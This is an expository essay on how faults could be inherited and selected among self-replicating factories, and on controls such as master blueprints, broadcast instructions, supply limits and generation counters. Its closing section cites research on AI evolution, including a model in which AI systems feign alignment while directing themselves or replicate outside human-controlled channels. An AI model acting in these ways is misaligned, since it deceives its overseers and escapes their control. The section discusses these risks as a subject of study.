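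An error in the machinery could do the same damage in one step. Each factory might test its offspring's checker on a damaged sample blueprint and adjust it until it gives the same answer as the factory's own checker. A factory whose checker always reports a match would then adjust every new checker to do the same. The fault would be heritable even though the blueprint correctly describes a working checker. To prevent this, the factory should compare the new checker's answer with the known correct answer instead.

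### Comparing with the original

A copied blueprint or part can be faithful to the original machine or only to its immediate parent. Freitas and Merkle discuss this distinction, which comes from Pavel Luksha, who studies self-reproduction. If each gauge may differ from its parent's by 0.01 mm, the error can grow well beyond 0.01 mm over the generations without any gauge failing inspection. Checking every gauge against the original with the same tolerance keeps those that pass within 0.01 mm of it.

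A factory that compares a new blueprint only with its own will miss any error that arose in its own file after the last check. The offspring's copy will match the altered file, which then becomes the standard for the next generation. If every generation also checks the blueprint against the operators' signature, an error missed by one faulty checker can still be caught by the next generation's checker.

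Parent machines are the easiest inspectors to provide because they are already there. But they also share the most faults with what they inspect, which is why the short gauge passed inspection.

A neighbouring factory that inspects the offspring may not have the same fault as the parent. This advantage shrinks if factories build their offspring nearby, since neighbours are then often close relatives. If space is limited, selection might also favour factories that wrongly reject their neighbours' offspring, because this would leave more room for their own. A neighbour's report would be more reliable if it led to a second inspection by another inspector instead of having the offspring scrapped immediately.

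Outside inspectors are the strongest option if they use instruments the factories did not make. Selection among the factories cannot remove the inspectors, but it can favour faults that they miss, as it did when Avida's programs evolved to pass a test. The difficulty is the workload, because inspectors in Ellery and Eiben's plan would have to examine more than a million new units in the last generation alone.

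Random inspection would reduce this burden. If inspectors examine 1% of factories, they have only a 1% chance of examining a single faulty one, but once its line has grown to 300 factories, they have a 95% chance of examining at least one of them. If they can recognise the fault and trace the factory's relatives through construction records, they can remove the whole line while it is still small, although sampling works best against variants that spread slowly.

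### Griffith's tiles

Saul Griffith's tiles are one of the few physical replicators that correct errors while building a copy. His MIT doctoral thesis, *Growing Machines* (2004), describes the experiments, and Griffith and colleagues published a short account in *Nature* in 2005.

Each tile was about 50 mm square, weighed about 26 grams, and contained a battery and a small processor. It had magnetic coils on its four sides for exchanging messages with its neighbours, and two latches for holding on to them. The tiles floated on an air table, where jets of air knocked them about at random. Each tile was green or yellow, so a string of them could represent a string of bits.

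Griffith started with a string of five tiles (green, green, yellow, yellow, green) and loose tiles of both colours. When a loose tile hit the string at the right place, it latched on and the tiles exchanged messages. Soft Machines' *Self-replicating (macro-)bots* explains that error correction followed this recognition step. Wrongly joined tiles separated, while a correct tile stayed and allowed the next one to join. When the copy was complete, the two strings separated, and both could serve as templates. The string produced three copies before Griffith ended the run. He used about 40 tiles in most of the experiments, and replication slowed as they ran out.

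The tiles also had to avoid errors in their messages. Each message had 12 bits, including a parity bit and four bits that never changed, and a tile ignored any message it didn't receive twice in a row. *Machines making other machines* (2005), a news report on the work, notes that the whole set of rules was surprisingly small.

Griffith did not report how many copying errors the rules prevented, but a related experiment shows what they could do. When he disconnected the batteries, the tiles locked together wherever they hit and stayed locked. They formed an irregular cluster with gaps, and a second run produced a different shape. With the batteries connected and a program that allowed growth at only one place at a time, the tiles formed a regular block without gaps.

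This accuracy took time. The block grew more slowly than the irregular clusters, and programs that accepted only the right colour took almost exactly twice as long as those that accepted either. If tiles could pass on their programs, selection for speed might therefore favour programs that no longer checked colours.

Griffith's strings of tiles could not pass on a faulty checker, because copies inherited only the order of colours. The researchers had installed the copying program in every tile. Freitas and Merkle contrast this arrangement, in which every part carries the copying logic, with one in which a central copying machine reads the string. If a defective tile accepted the wrong colour, the next copy would repeat the mistake, but it would be made of new tiles that could still check colours. A factory could get the same protection by fitting its offspring with checkers made elsewhere.

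### Parts that snap into place

The tiles also corrected errors of position. A latch could catch a tile that arrived up to about 30 degrees askew, and further jostling then aligned it as well as a tile that had arrived straight. An earlier, purely mechanical version worked less well. In a ten-hour run, some pairs of tiles broke apart, and Griffith was unsure whether the pairs had produced a copy.

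A factory built from such pieces could tolerate inaccurate robots. If blocks snap into place whenever a robot puts them within 2 mm of the right position, a robot that is 1 mm out will build as accurately as a perfect one. The next robot's arm will be exactly 30 blocks long, or perhaps 29 or 31 if something goes wrong, and an inspector can catch the mistake by counting blocks. In Orgel's feedback rule, *b* is zero for placement errors of less than 2 mm. Larger errors become whole-block errors, which the factory can check for much as it checks data.

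The weakness is that the blocks themselves can be the wrong size. If each is 0.01 mm too long, an arm 30 blocks long will be 0.3 mm too long. If a factory shapes its blocks with a mould copied from older blocks, the new blocks can inherit an error in size. They will all still fit together, just as the parts made with the short gauge did. Importing the blocks would prevent this kind of inheritance.

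Molecules avoid the problem, because every molecule of a given kind has the same structure. *Self-replication and evolution of DNA crystals* (2005) shows how to lower the copying error rate as far as necessary in crystals that grow from DNA tiles and copy a pattern from layer to layer. It adapts error-correction methods from earlier work on self-assembly. But a factory that works with ordinary steel does not have identical building blocks, so it needs some other way to control their shape and size.

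### Flat surfaces without a master

Some shapes can be made accurately without an accurate example to copy. The classic case is the three-plate method for making flat surfaces, which the engineer Joseph Whitworth popularised in the nineteenth century. A worker coats one metal plate with dye, presses it against another, and scrapes away the high spots the dye reveals. The worker uses three plates and compares them in every combination, because with only two, one could become a shallow dome and the other a matching bowl.

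If *a*, *b* and *c* are the heights of corresponding points above or below a perfect plane, the plates fit in pairs only when

a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and c + a = 0

The first two equations give *a* = *c*, and the third then makes both zero, so all three plates must be flat. The test can miss a twist, like that of a propeller blade, because identically twisted plates fit together face to face, but turning one plate 90 degrees reveals it.

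A factory that used this method would not pass on the curvature of its own plates, however bad they were. Some other measurements can also be made without a master. The angles around a full circle must add up to 360 degrees, for example, so a factory can find the errors in a set of divisions meant to be equal by measuring them against one another. But neither method gives a length, so a factory with three perfectly flat plates could not use them to discover that its 100 mm gauge was 99.9 mm long.

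### Measuring against light

Keeping lengths accurate requires a standard from outside the line of factories. The operators could keep a master gauge and compare every factory's gauge with it. Each gauge would then contain only the error from its own comparison, not the errors of all its ancestors. The master can wear out, and a growing industry would need many copies of it, but the operators could make every copy directly from the master.

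Light provides a natural standard of length that does not wear out. In an interferometer, a laser beam splits in two, one half reflects off a moving mirror, and the halves recombine to form bright and dark bands. A common red laser has a wavelength of about 633 nanometres, and the pattern repeats each time the mirror moves half a wavelength. Moving the mirror the length of a correct 100 mm gauge produces about 316,000 repeats. The short gauge would produce about 316 fewer, so the factory could detect the error even if it had never had a correct gauge.

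The measuring instrument can still be wrong. A steel gauge 100 mm long grows by about 0.001 mm for each degree of warming, so a factory with a faulty thermometer could correct for temperature by the wrong amount. If the factory calibrates its offspring's thermometer against its own, the offspring can inherit the fault too. The factory could check its thermometer independently against the freezing point of water.

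The instruments may also be hard to make. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, lists precision bearings and sensors among the hardest parts for a replicator to make itself. This is a disadvantage for a factory meant to be fully independent, but it may make the factory safer. If sensors have to come from outside, each generation gets measuring instruments that its parent did not make. Marinko also warns that repair systems age. Instruments age too, so calibrating a factory only when it is new is not enough.

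### Which faults do these methods stop?

The short gauge and the brass pin call for different remedies.

| Method | Inherited fault it can stop | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signature from the operators | Altered blueprint | Misreading of a correct blueprint; wrong dimensions |
| Parts that snap into place | Small errors of position | Blocks of the wrong size or material |
| Three-plate method | Curved or twisted surfaces | Wrong length |
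| Calibration against light or a master gauge | Short or long gauge | Wrong material; misread part number |

None of these methods would reliably catch the brass pins, because they could be the right size and in the right place. A test for material would find them, since most steel is magnetic and brass is not, but inspectors would have to know that the pins should be steel.

A more general test would give every new constructor the same blueprint and compare what it builds with samples kept by the operators. This would reveal even misreadings that did not affect the constructor's own body. The blueprint would have to use every part number, including those the factory does not currently need, because a test limited to ordinary production would miss the loss of unused entries that Baugh and McMullin observed.

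## Does broadcasting the instructions remove heredity?

Another way to deal with errors in stored blueprints is to build machines that store no blueprints. In a broadcast architecture, one central computer holds the plans and sends instructions to many simple constructors, which carry out each instruction as it arrives. No constructor contains a description of itself, so none can pass on a faulty description. But a constructor can still pass an error in its body to the machines it builds.

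### One computer and many arms

Imagine a hall with 1,000 identical robot arms, each beside a tray of parts. A computer transmits "move 40 steps left", then "close the gripper", then "move 25 steps up", and all the arms do the same thing at the same time. By the end of the sequence, each arm has built another arm. The computer repeats the sequence, and 2,000 arms build 2,000 more. When the operators have enough arms, they transmit a different sequence and the arms make goods.

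Freitas and Merkle trace part of the idea to Richard Laing, who described a floating machine controlled by signals that spread through the surrounding fluid. According to Laing, a machine can have a simpler structure if it receives more signals or more complex ones.

NASA's 1980 study considered a similar option in its chapter on the lunar factory, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982). The main design was autonomous, and the team estimated that a full description of it would take about 272 billion bits. But they also thought workers on Earth could control the factory directly and supply the information it needed to replicate, or supervise a computer on the Moon that handled routine work. NASA's abstract of the chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), describes the proposed factory as "remotely controlled".

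Drexler applied the idea to molecular machines in *Nanosystems* (1992). Freitas and Merkle describe his design, an assembler with about 100 moving parts that receives its instructions as pressure changes in the surrounding liquid. Its 20 kinds of piston each move at a different pressure. Any number of identical assemblers in the same liquid would make the same motions together, and each could build something as complex as itself in about a day.

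Merkle's first design, also from 1992, gave each assembler a small computer that stored the part of the broadcast meant for that assembler. By the end of that year he had moved the computer out of the assemblers. He called the resulting devices "gutless wonders". Freitas and Merkle recount that they could barely interpret an order such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left".

Two later projects used larger parts. In 2000 the company Zyvex designed a microscopic robot arm that would pick up ready-made parts and build a second arm on a facing surface. The two arms would build two more, and so on, while an outside computer drove all the arms on a surface in step. Jackrit Suthakorn built a robot that drove itself along painted lines between three stations, where it assembled copies of itself from complex parts. Freitas and Merkle call the system semi-autonomous because a human operator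 controlled the robot remotely at each station.

### The comparison with cells

Freitas and Merkle compare the broadcast architecture with a living cell and with the Connection Machine, a parallel computer in which one complex processor sent instructions to many simple ones. In a cell, the nucleus holds the DNA and sends out RNA messages, which up to ten million ribosomes elsewhere in the cell follow to build proteins. Blocking the messages stops production. In one experiment they cite, blocking a single type of message cut production of the protein it encodes by 98%.

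But ribosomes consist partly of proteins that other ribosomes make, so the feedback that worried Orgel could affect them even if every message were correct.

The comparison also holds only within a single cell. When a cell divides, it copies its DNA, so its descendants can inherit copying errors. A broadcast system avoids this as long as nobody copies the central computer's plans along with the constructors.

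### What broadcasting achieves

Radiation might change a 20-day test run to a 4-day one in a stored blueprint, but a constructor that receives its instructions by broadcast doesn't store that number. The constructor is also simpler, with fewer parts to build and fewer that can go wrong, and the operators can switch it to a new product by changing the broadcast.

If the constructors halt whenever they lose the signal, stopping the signal stops replication. Freitas and Merkle quote the rules of *BattleBots*, a televised robot-fighting contest, as a model for this requirement. Each robot must cut power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing its control signal.

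Another benefit of a shared signal is that it keeps all the constructors at the same pace. A constructor that could work twice as fast as the others would still have to wait for the next command, so it would not copy itself any sooner. This removes much of the advantage that made variants spread in the earlier examples. Selection could still favour constructors whose offspring were more likely to work.

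Construction errors would still occur. Drexler's assembler could have an error rate as high as one in 100 million operations. It performs about 200 operations a second, or 17 million a day, so at that error rate about one copy in six would contain an error.

### Do simple constructors replicate slowly?

Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, compares a simple replicator with a complex one. The simple one is a molecular robot arm with a receiver for broadcast instructions. The complex one has about 100 specialised assembly lines, along with conveyors and general-purpose arms. If a replicator consists of *n* working units that each perform *a* operations a second, and a copy takes *s* operations to build, the time it needs to copy itself is

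g = s / (na)

Adding a second identical arm gains nothing, because it doubles *n* but also roughly doubles *s*. Specialised machines help because each is simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm.

Hall then estimates how long each design would take to reach 10^20 atom placements a second, the output he treats as large enough for everyday products.

| Design | Time per copy | Generations | Total time |
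|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple | 28 hours | 60 | 69 days |
| Complex | 2 milliseconds | 17 | 34 milliseconds |

The second row assumes that a complex replicator already exists. A single simple arm would need more than 600 years to build one. Hall proposes letting the simple arm copy itself for 17 generations and then setting all 131,072 arms to work on the first complex replicator, which would be ready after 21.5 days.

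These figures are for two imaginary machines at opposite extremes, and they reflect the effect of simplicity more than the effect of broadcasting. The simple arm is slow mainly because it takes about 10,000 tiny steps to place each atom. Specialised machines could also follow a broadcast, although Hall expects that the speed of delivering instructions would eventually limit them.

The number of generations also matters for evolution, although Hall was not concerned with that. Suppose an ordinary constructor produces a working offspring from 90% of broadcasts, and a variant from 95%. The ratio of variants to ordinary constructors then grows by a factor of 1.95/1.90 each generation. Over 60 generations it increases nearly fivefold, but over 17 only about 1.6-fold. Switching early to a different kind of machine therefore leaves selection fewer generations in which to act.

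### Faults that pass from body to body

Suppose constructors respond to the command "one step" by turning a screw that should move the cutting tool 0.1 mm. In one constructor, the screw's thread is 1% too coarse, so each step moves the tool 0.101 mm. When the broadcast orders a cut of 3,000 steps for a new arm, the arm comes out 303 mm long instead of 300 mm. If the constructor also uses its own screw as the guide for cutting its offspring's screw, the new thread will be 1% too coarse too. The offspring and its descendants will then make the same error in response to the same correct broadcast.

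In the earlier formula, next machine = F(m, b), broadcasting gives every constructor the same blueprint *b*, but the machinery *m* can still vary. Clark and colleagues' simulation produced two kinds of constructor that each made more of their own kind using the same unchanged blueprint.

A constructor can also pass on a misreading of the commands. If a constructor that builds with symmetrical parts has its wires crossed, so that "left" moves its arm to the right, it builds a mirror image of the machine that the broadcast describes. It also fits the motor that responds to "left" on the opposite side from the one specified. The offspring may work perfectly well, but it therefore also moves right when told to move left, and builds more mirror images.

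Most misreadings would probably stop a constructor from reproducing. A constructor that responds to only a few simple commands can also misread them in fewer ways than one that interprets a whole blueprint, which is an advantage of the broadcast architecture.

But broadcasting makes individual faults harder to correct. The operator of Suthakorn's robot could have noticed a crooked part and straightened it. A computer that sends the same signal to a thousand constructors cannot make just one of them take shorter steps unless it has a separate channel to that machine. The operators would need to calibrate each new constructor against an outside standard, as they would in a factory that stored its own blueprint.

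### Commands meant for other machines

If all the constructors do the same thing, the operators don't need to address commands to particular machines. Constructors that do different things would need addresses, and receivers can get these wrong. Drexler's pistons have a related problem within each assembler. Raising the pressure to move one kind of piston also moves those that respond to the pressures in between, so the instructions have to allow for these movements. A piston that responded at the wrong pressure would carry out the wrong command.

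Such a fault could restore the advantage that a shared pace takes away. Suppose that in each cycle the operators send the copying commands to one constructor in ten, while the rest make goods. The population then grows by 10% per cycle. A constructor whose receiver accepts every copying command, even those meant for others, copies itself in every cycle. If its offspring inherit the faulty receiver and can get enough parts, their number doubles each cycle. Descendants of a single variant among 1,000 constructors would be a majority after 12 cycles.

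Jacobstein suggests encrypting broadcast instructions. If each group of constructors had its own key, a faulty receiver could pick up another group's commands but not decode them. The operators would have to install the keys themselves, because a constructor that copied keys into its offspring could pass on the wrong one. Encryption would also complicate the receiver, giving up some of the simplicity that broadcasting was meant to provide.

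### When constructors regain a memory

Dercuano's *Approaches to limiting self-replication* describes the broadcast architecture as one in which no robot ever contains the full construction program at once. Designers once had a reason to leave the program out of the robots, because storing it took a lot of space. Memory is now so compact that NASA's 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes) would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

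Designers would have practical reasons to add some memory. Merkle's first assembler stored enough instructions to keep working until the next broadcast. The early robots in Hall's plan have no onboard control, but later ones have their own computers. Freitas and Merkle prefer central control for safety, although they acknowledge that local control is more adaptable and robust.

A constructor can store a few instructions without creating heredity. If a bit changes in the store, the constructor may build one faulty machine, but the next broadcast overwrites the error. The error becomes heritable if the constructor copies its own store into its offspring's and nothing overwrites the copy. A store large enough to hold the whole building sequence is a blueprint, even if its designers don't call it one.

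Learning can have the same effect. If a constructor learns to finish sooner by skipping a measurement, and passes its settings to its offspring, they inherit the shortcut. Freitas and Merkle warn that replicators become less safe as they gather information from more sources and pass more versatile memories to their offspring. Giving each new constructor an empty memory that only the broadcast could fill would prevent this kind of inheritance.

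### One mistake in every machine

A mistake in the broadcast itself affects every machine at once. If the computer transmits a 4-day test run instead of a 20-day one, all the factories use the short test. The error gives no factory an advantage over another, so selection cannot act on it. A corrected broadcast restores the full test for the next generation.

A faulty broadcast could still do severe damage. Suppose 1,000 factories each store a blueprint, and each blueprint has an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing a serious error. The expected number of faulty factories is 0.001. If all 1,000 instead rely on one broadcast with the same chance of error, the expected number is still 0.001, but a serious error would make every factory faulty at once. A digital signature would not help if the operators had signed the mistaken instructions themselves. They could reduce the danger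 by testing each new sequence on a few isolated constructors first.

Correcting the broadcast, like correcting a corrupted blueprint, might not undo all the damage. If the mistake had already given some constructors coarse screws, those constructors would keep making more coarse screws.

### How far away can the computer be?

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so a distant controller has to wait to see the result of each command. The table shows the total waiting time for a job of a million steps if the controller checked each step before sending the next command.

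| Location of the constructor | Round trip for a signal | Waiting time for a million steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moon | 2.6 seconds | 30 days |
| Mars at its nearest | 6 minutes | 12 years |
| Mars at its farthest | 45 minutes | 85 years |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 8.5 years | 8.5 million years |

Step-by-step control from Earth might therefore be tolerable on the Moon, but it would be hopeless on Mars for any job that needed so many checks. Data volume is a smaller problem. Sending the full description of NASA's factory over the factory's one-year replication time would take only about 8,600 bits a second, although detailed commands for every movement would require much more.

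The controller could avoid the wait by sending all the commands without checking the results. This might work for Zyvex's arms, which find identical parts in exactly the expected places, but it would be risky for a robot digging up Martian soil. At one command a second, a robot on Mars that dropped a part would carry out about 360 to 2,700 more commands before a correction could arrive from Earth. A robot near Proxima Centauri would carry out about 270 million.

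A better solution would be to put a central computer at each site and still store no plans in the constructors. But if the machines at one site set up another, they have to supply it with a computer and a copy of the plans. The site as a whole then passes on its plans, much as a dividing cell passes on its DNA. There would be far fewer copies to check than if every constructor carried one, but an error in the plans sent to one new site could spread to every site descended from it.

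## Would central blueprints, parts or production prevent selection?

Factories that work at their own pace can still depend on a central source of blueprints, parts or production. If they download every blueprint from one master file, blueprint errors don't accumulate over the generations. If they import some materials or parts from one supplier, that supplier can halt their growth, but the factories can usually still compete. Building all the factories in a single plant ends nearly all inheritance between machines, but it also gives up most of the growth that makes replication attractive. People may still select among the designs under any of these arrangements.

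### One master blueprint

Suppose that one blueprint copy in a thousand contains an error. If each factory copies its own blueprint for its offspring, errors build up along the line. Ignoring selection and the rare error that reverses an earlier one, the share of lines with an altered blueprint after n generations is

1 − 0.999^n

If each factory's blueprint comes straight from the master, only one copying step separates them, however many generations have passed.

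| Generations | Altered, if factories copy their parents' blueprints | Altered, if factories copy the master |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |

A bad download can still produce a faulty factory. That factory might run 4-day tests instead of 20-day ones, but its offspring would come from a fresh download of the master file and run the full test. The advantage of the shorter test would last only one generation, so selection could not make it more common. A manufacturer could combine the master file with error-correcting codes, which make such errors rarer.

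Distance matters less for a central blueprint than for step-by-step remote instructions, because a factory needs only one file for each copy of itself that it builds. At a million bits a second, the 272 billion bits that NASA estimated for its lunar factory would take about three days to arrive. A busy industry would probably want several download sites. Each site should copy the original file rather than another site's version.

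Central blueprints may not prevent selection if a factory can skip the download. Engineers might want each factory to keep its last blueprint in case the connection failed. Suppose the download takes 3 of the 100 days a factory needs to copy itself, and an error in the stored file causes the factory to reuse that file instead. The factory then needs only 97 days, and its offspring receive the same altered file. The ratio of these factories to ordinary ones would double about every nine years, and any later errors in their blueprints would be heritable too. Building factories without the equipment to copy a blueprint into their offspring would make this much less likely.

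Even a perfect master file would not correct the short gauge or the brass pin.

### Materials from one supplier

Operators can also control the supply of vitamin parts, which a factory cannot make for itself. In a medical example from Freitas and Merkle, researchers removed the gene for making thymidine, a component of DNA, from a bacterium designed to live in the gut. The bacteria get thymidine from the gut but die within 72 hours outside it.

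Ellery and Eiben propose two such controls for their lunar machines.

| Material | Source | What the machines could not make without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium and chlorine, as salt | Earth | Some motor magnets, clear glass, pressure and light sensors, silicone plastics and oils |
| Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium | Asteroid metals from central mines at the Moon's south pole | Other motor magnets, tool steel, vacuum-tube cathodes, light sensors |

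Salt is also necessary for the process that extracts metals from lunar minerals, so cutting off either supply would cripple the whole industry. Because one source is on Earth and the other is on the Moon, a single accident is unlikely to disable both controls. Chemical elements are suitable for this kind of control because no copying error could enable a factory to make one. But the element has to be scarce locally, and Ellery and Eiben note that the salt control would not work on Mars.

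These controls limit the number of machines, but how operators divide supplies determines which machines multiply. Suppose they deliver only half of what the factories could use. If they fill orders as they arrive, a factory that skips its test run can order every 80 days instead of every 100, so it gets more material and still multiplies faster. If every factory instead receives enough for one copy every 200 days, both kinds have to wait for supplies, and skipping the test run gives no advantage.

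Rationing favours a different variant, though, one that needs less of the scarce material. A factory that needed 10% less could build ten copies from the deliveries an ordinary factory uses for nine, and the ratio of its descendants to ordinary factories would double about every seven years. Paegel and Joyce's RNA responded to scarcity in much the same way.

A variant might also find a substitute for a controlled material. Freitas and Merkle suggest classifying replicators by how many kinds of material they can use. One small marine bacterium can grow on only a few sugars and amino acids, while *E. coli* has at least 285 systems for taking in different substances. A factory that can use many materials is less affected by shortages but is also more likely to have a way around a supply control.

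Old machines are another source of tungsten and cobalt. If the operators closed the mines at the south pole, and each dismantled machine yielded enough of both metals for one new machine, the population could no longer grow but could keep replacing itself. Selection would then favour the machines that were quickest to take others apart.

A supplier could use Ellery and Eiben's materials to stop growth but not inheritance, because a factory with a short gauge can use the salt as well as any other factory. To interrupt inheritance, the supplier would have to provide the parts that carry it, such as gauges, racks of samples and the devices that check blueprints. These parts could be much lighter than the salt. Each factory might need only one 100 mm gauge, if the designers also prevented factories from making their own.

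### Counting the generations

A factory could also carry its own limit on replication. Human cells do this with telomeres, caps of repeated DNA at the ends of chromosomes. A telomere loses 50 to 200 units each time the cell divides, and after about 50 divisions the cell stops dividing.

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery proposes a mechanical version. Each machine's blueprint memory has a tail of blank cells. Before reproducing, the machine removes one cell from its tail, then gives its offspring a tail of the same reduced length. When the tail is gone, copying stops. Ellery prefers this to lowering a number in memory because a physical change is more robust. With two offspring per machine in each generation, a tail of 13 cells limits the population to about 1.5 million.

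To give two offspring tails of equal length, the machine needs a second counter that tracks how many it has built in that generation. Ellery warns that a fault in this counter could lead to uncontrolled replication, which he compares to cancer. In 85–90% of human tumours, the cells make an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres, which lets them keep dividing.

As a last layer of defence, Ellery suggests storing a computer virus in each machine that activates if the machine starts a third offspring in one generation. The virus would disable the machine's neural circuits. Setting all their connections to zero would be the simplest method, but thin metal whiskers sometimes grow on electronics and might reconnect them. Ellery therefore suggests that the virus instead change the circuits so that they can only reproduce their own settings.

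A generation limit removes most of the advantage of speed, though Ellery does not discuss this effect. A line that skips its test run finishes 13 generations in 1,040 days instead of 1,300 but ends up with the same number of machines. It gains a lasting advantage only if materials run out before the slower lines finish.

But any line that escapes the limit has a large advantage. If a machine fails once to remove a cell, its branch gets one extra generation and at most triples in size. If the failure is heritable, the line keeps tripling after all the others have stopped. Reaching the full population takes about 1.6 million builds, so if one build in a million produced a heritable failure, the chance of at least one line escaping the limit would be about 80%.

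The failure could be heritable even if the blueprint is correct, because each machine makes its offspring's tail to match its own. If a machine with 3 cells left mistakenly gave its offspring 30, that offspring's line could continue for 30 more generations. The operators could prevent this by making the tails themselves and supplying them as vitamin parts, but then they would have to track which machine should get which tail.

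### Building every machine in one place

Ellery and Eiben classify populations of machines by where production takes place and whether the copies vary.

| | Central production | Distributed production |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Conventional factory | Self-replicators that do not evolve |
| Varied copies | EvoSphere | Self-replicators that evolve |

A conventional factory breaks the line of descent because the machines it ships don't build other machines. A bent arm on one robot doesn't affect the next, because the factory's own tools make both. Freitas and Merkle similarly recommend keeping any replicators inside controlled factories and shipping only products that cannot replicate. If a factory also makes its own replacement tools, those tools can pass on errors, and all its products may get worse together. But if there is only one factory, no competing line can outgrow it.

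Central production does not have to prevent evolution. EvoSphere is Eiben's concept for evolving robots under human control. A "birth clinic" builds each robot, a nursery lets it learn to use its body, and an arena tests it at its task. Only successful robots may reproduce. Their digital blueprints can mix freely, but only the clinic can turn a blueprint into a robot. If the operators switch the clinic off, reproduction and evolution stop, although the existing robots keep running.

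In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) add that a clinic could limit how many robots it builds each day and test each one before release. It could also inspect a new blueprint and destroy it before building anything. They describe a facility in Bristol that builds robots from digital blueprints without human hands. Current printers can't make a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors, so robot arms in such systems add ready-made components to the printed parts.

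Selection can be even more centralised than this. In *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024), one small robot acted as the master of a swarm. It sent control programs to the other robots, collected their scores, chose the best program and produced altered versions for the next round. The robots' bodies did not reproduce, and no robot could spread its own program, but the population still evolved because the master was designed to select.

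Eiben and colleagues also consider how evolving robots might escape control. The robots might reproduce outside the clinic, though the researchers think this very unlikely. Operators could make it harder by controlling a necessary ingredient. The robots might also stop sharing data about their behaviour, so each should carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Or they might evolve large eyes or appealing sounds, and people might become too fond of them to switch off the clinic. Robots could evolve such features without being intelligent, if people's affection affected which ones reproduced.

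Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, warn generally that evolution may find solutions that designers did not foresee. But central production makes it hard for simple machines to evolve the ability to copy themselves. A robot that has never built anything would need many coordinated changes before it could build another robot, whereas a factory that already copies itself may need only one error to do so faster.

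### What centralisation costs

Ellery and Eiben consider full centralisation the most aggressive defence but reject it as impractical because it gives up so much of the benefit of self-replication. The table shows the very large difference in growth, based on each builder working on one machine at a time and a target of at least a million machines. The middle row is a possible compromise in which one plant builds 100 plants of a second type, each of those builds 100 of a third type, and each of those builds 100 working machines. No plant can build another of its own type.

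| Arrangement | Time needed, in units of one build | Most building steps from the original |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every machine copies itself twice per generation | 26 | 13 |
| Three fixed tiers | 300 | 3 |
| One plant builds everything | 1,000,000 | 1 |

A plant with 10,000 assembly lines could do the last job in 100 build times, but somebody would have to build the lines first. Production in tiers is about twelve times slower than self-replication, but errors can pass through at most three steps, and no line can outgrow the others by copying itself. Designing three types of plant would take more work, and the industry would stop growing once the tiers were full.

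Central supply also slows growth. Ellery and Eiben warn that supply hubs become bottlenecks as the population grows. The last generation of their machines numbers about a million, so if each needed only 10 kg of salt, Earth would have to send more than 10,000 tonnes for that generation. If the hub could supply only 1,000 new machines a year, the industry would grow by 1,000 a year however many machines it already had.

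Distance lengthens the delay and weakens the control. Good opportunities to launch to Mars come about every 26 months, so a Martian industry that relied on imports would need a large stockpile. Factories that double every 100 days could multiply more than 200-fold between deliveries. If the stockpile were big enough to support that growth, a decision to stop supplies might come too late.

Relying on one central source also carries risks. An accident at the only mine would halt every factory, and anyone who seized the mine or the master blueprint would control the industry. A second supplier would reduce both risks, but stopping growth would then require both suppliers to cooperate.

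If central control stops communicating with the factories, the effect depends on the kind of control. Freitas and Merkle quote Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which people cannot tell a network of automatic factories that a war is over, so the factories keep using up resources. Control that relies on a stop signal fails in this way. Factories that depend on regular deliveries would instead stop once their stocks ran out, which is safer but could be disastrous for anyone who relied on their products.

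Ellery and Eiben doubt that people can fully control evolving or learning machines, and write that "partial control is no control" because it creates an illusion of safety. That is too strong as a general rule, since a master file prevents most inherited blueprint errors without being perfect. Their warning fits generation counters much better, because one heritable failure is enough to start a line with no generation limit.

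### When people select the designs

Even if machines can't pass on their differences, people may still choose which designs to build. Suppose a company keeps 20 master blueprints. Each year it drops the one whose factories produce the least and replaces it with an edited copy of the most productive one. The blueprints multiply, vary and pass on their features, so they meet Maynard Smith's conditions for a unit of evolution even if no factory copies itself. RepRap's designs changed in much this way.

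This kind of selection can be much faster than competition among factories. The 11-month variant in the earlier example could need two centuries to catch up, but a company could adopt its blueprint everywhere in one round of replacement. Brittleness doesn't protect against this kind of selection either, because engineers can change several parts at once. But they can also foresee some harmful effects and reject a design before anyone builds it.

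Recent arguments about whether human choice makes selection safe concern AI systems, but they also apply to factory designs. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolutionary forces influence which AI systems people copy and which disappear, even though people oversee their development. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that the selection of AI systems is closer to domestication. Breeders can select for obedience and against aggression, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish traits. Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and who controls reproduction.

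In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want central human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". But in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people have to judge a complex system by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures.

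This objection is also strong for factories. Suppose a new blueprint saves time but causes one serious accident per 10,000 factory-years. A one-year trial with 100 factories has about a 1% chance of including an accident. If the company then adopts the blueprint in a million factories, it should expect about 100 accidents a year. Breeders can measure output every day, but they can select for safety only as far as they can measure it.

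*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models other ways human control could fail. People decide which AI systems to deploy, fund and replicate, and the systems can respond in four ways. In one, a system accepts a disadvantage to appear aligned with human interests while continuing to direct itself. In another, it accepts a disadvantage to replicate outside the channels that people control.

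A factory blueprint could do well in the first of these ways without any intelligence, as the factory with the faulty bearing did when it passed its ten-minute inspection in the earlier example. It would be much harder for a factory to replicate outside human control if its blueprints, gauges and scarce materials all came from a central source. But a rival company could still copy the blueprint and sell the faster factories with less testing.
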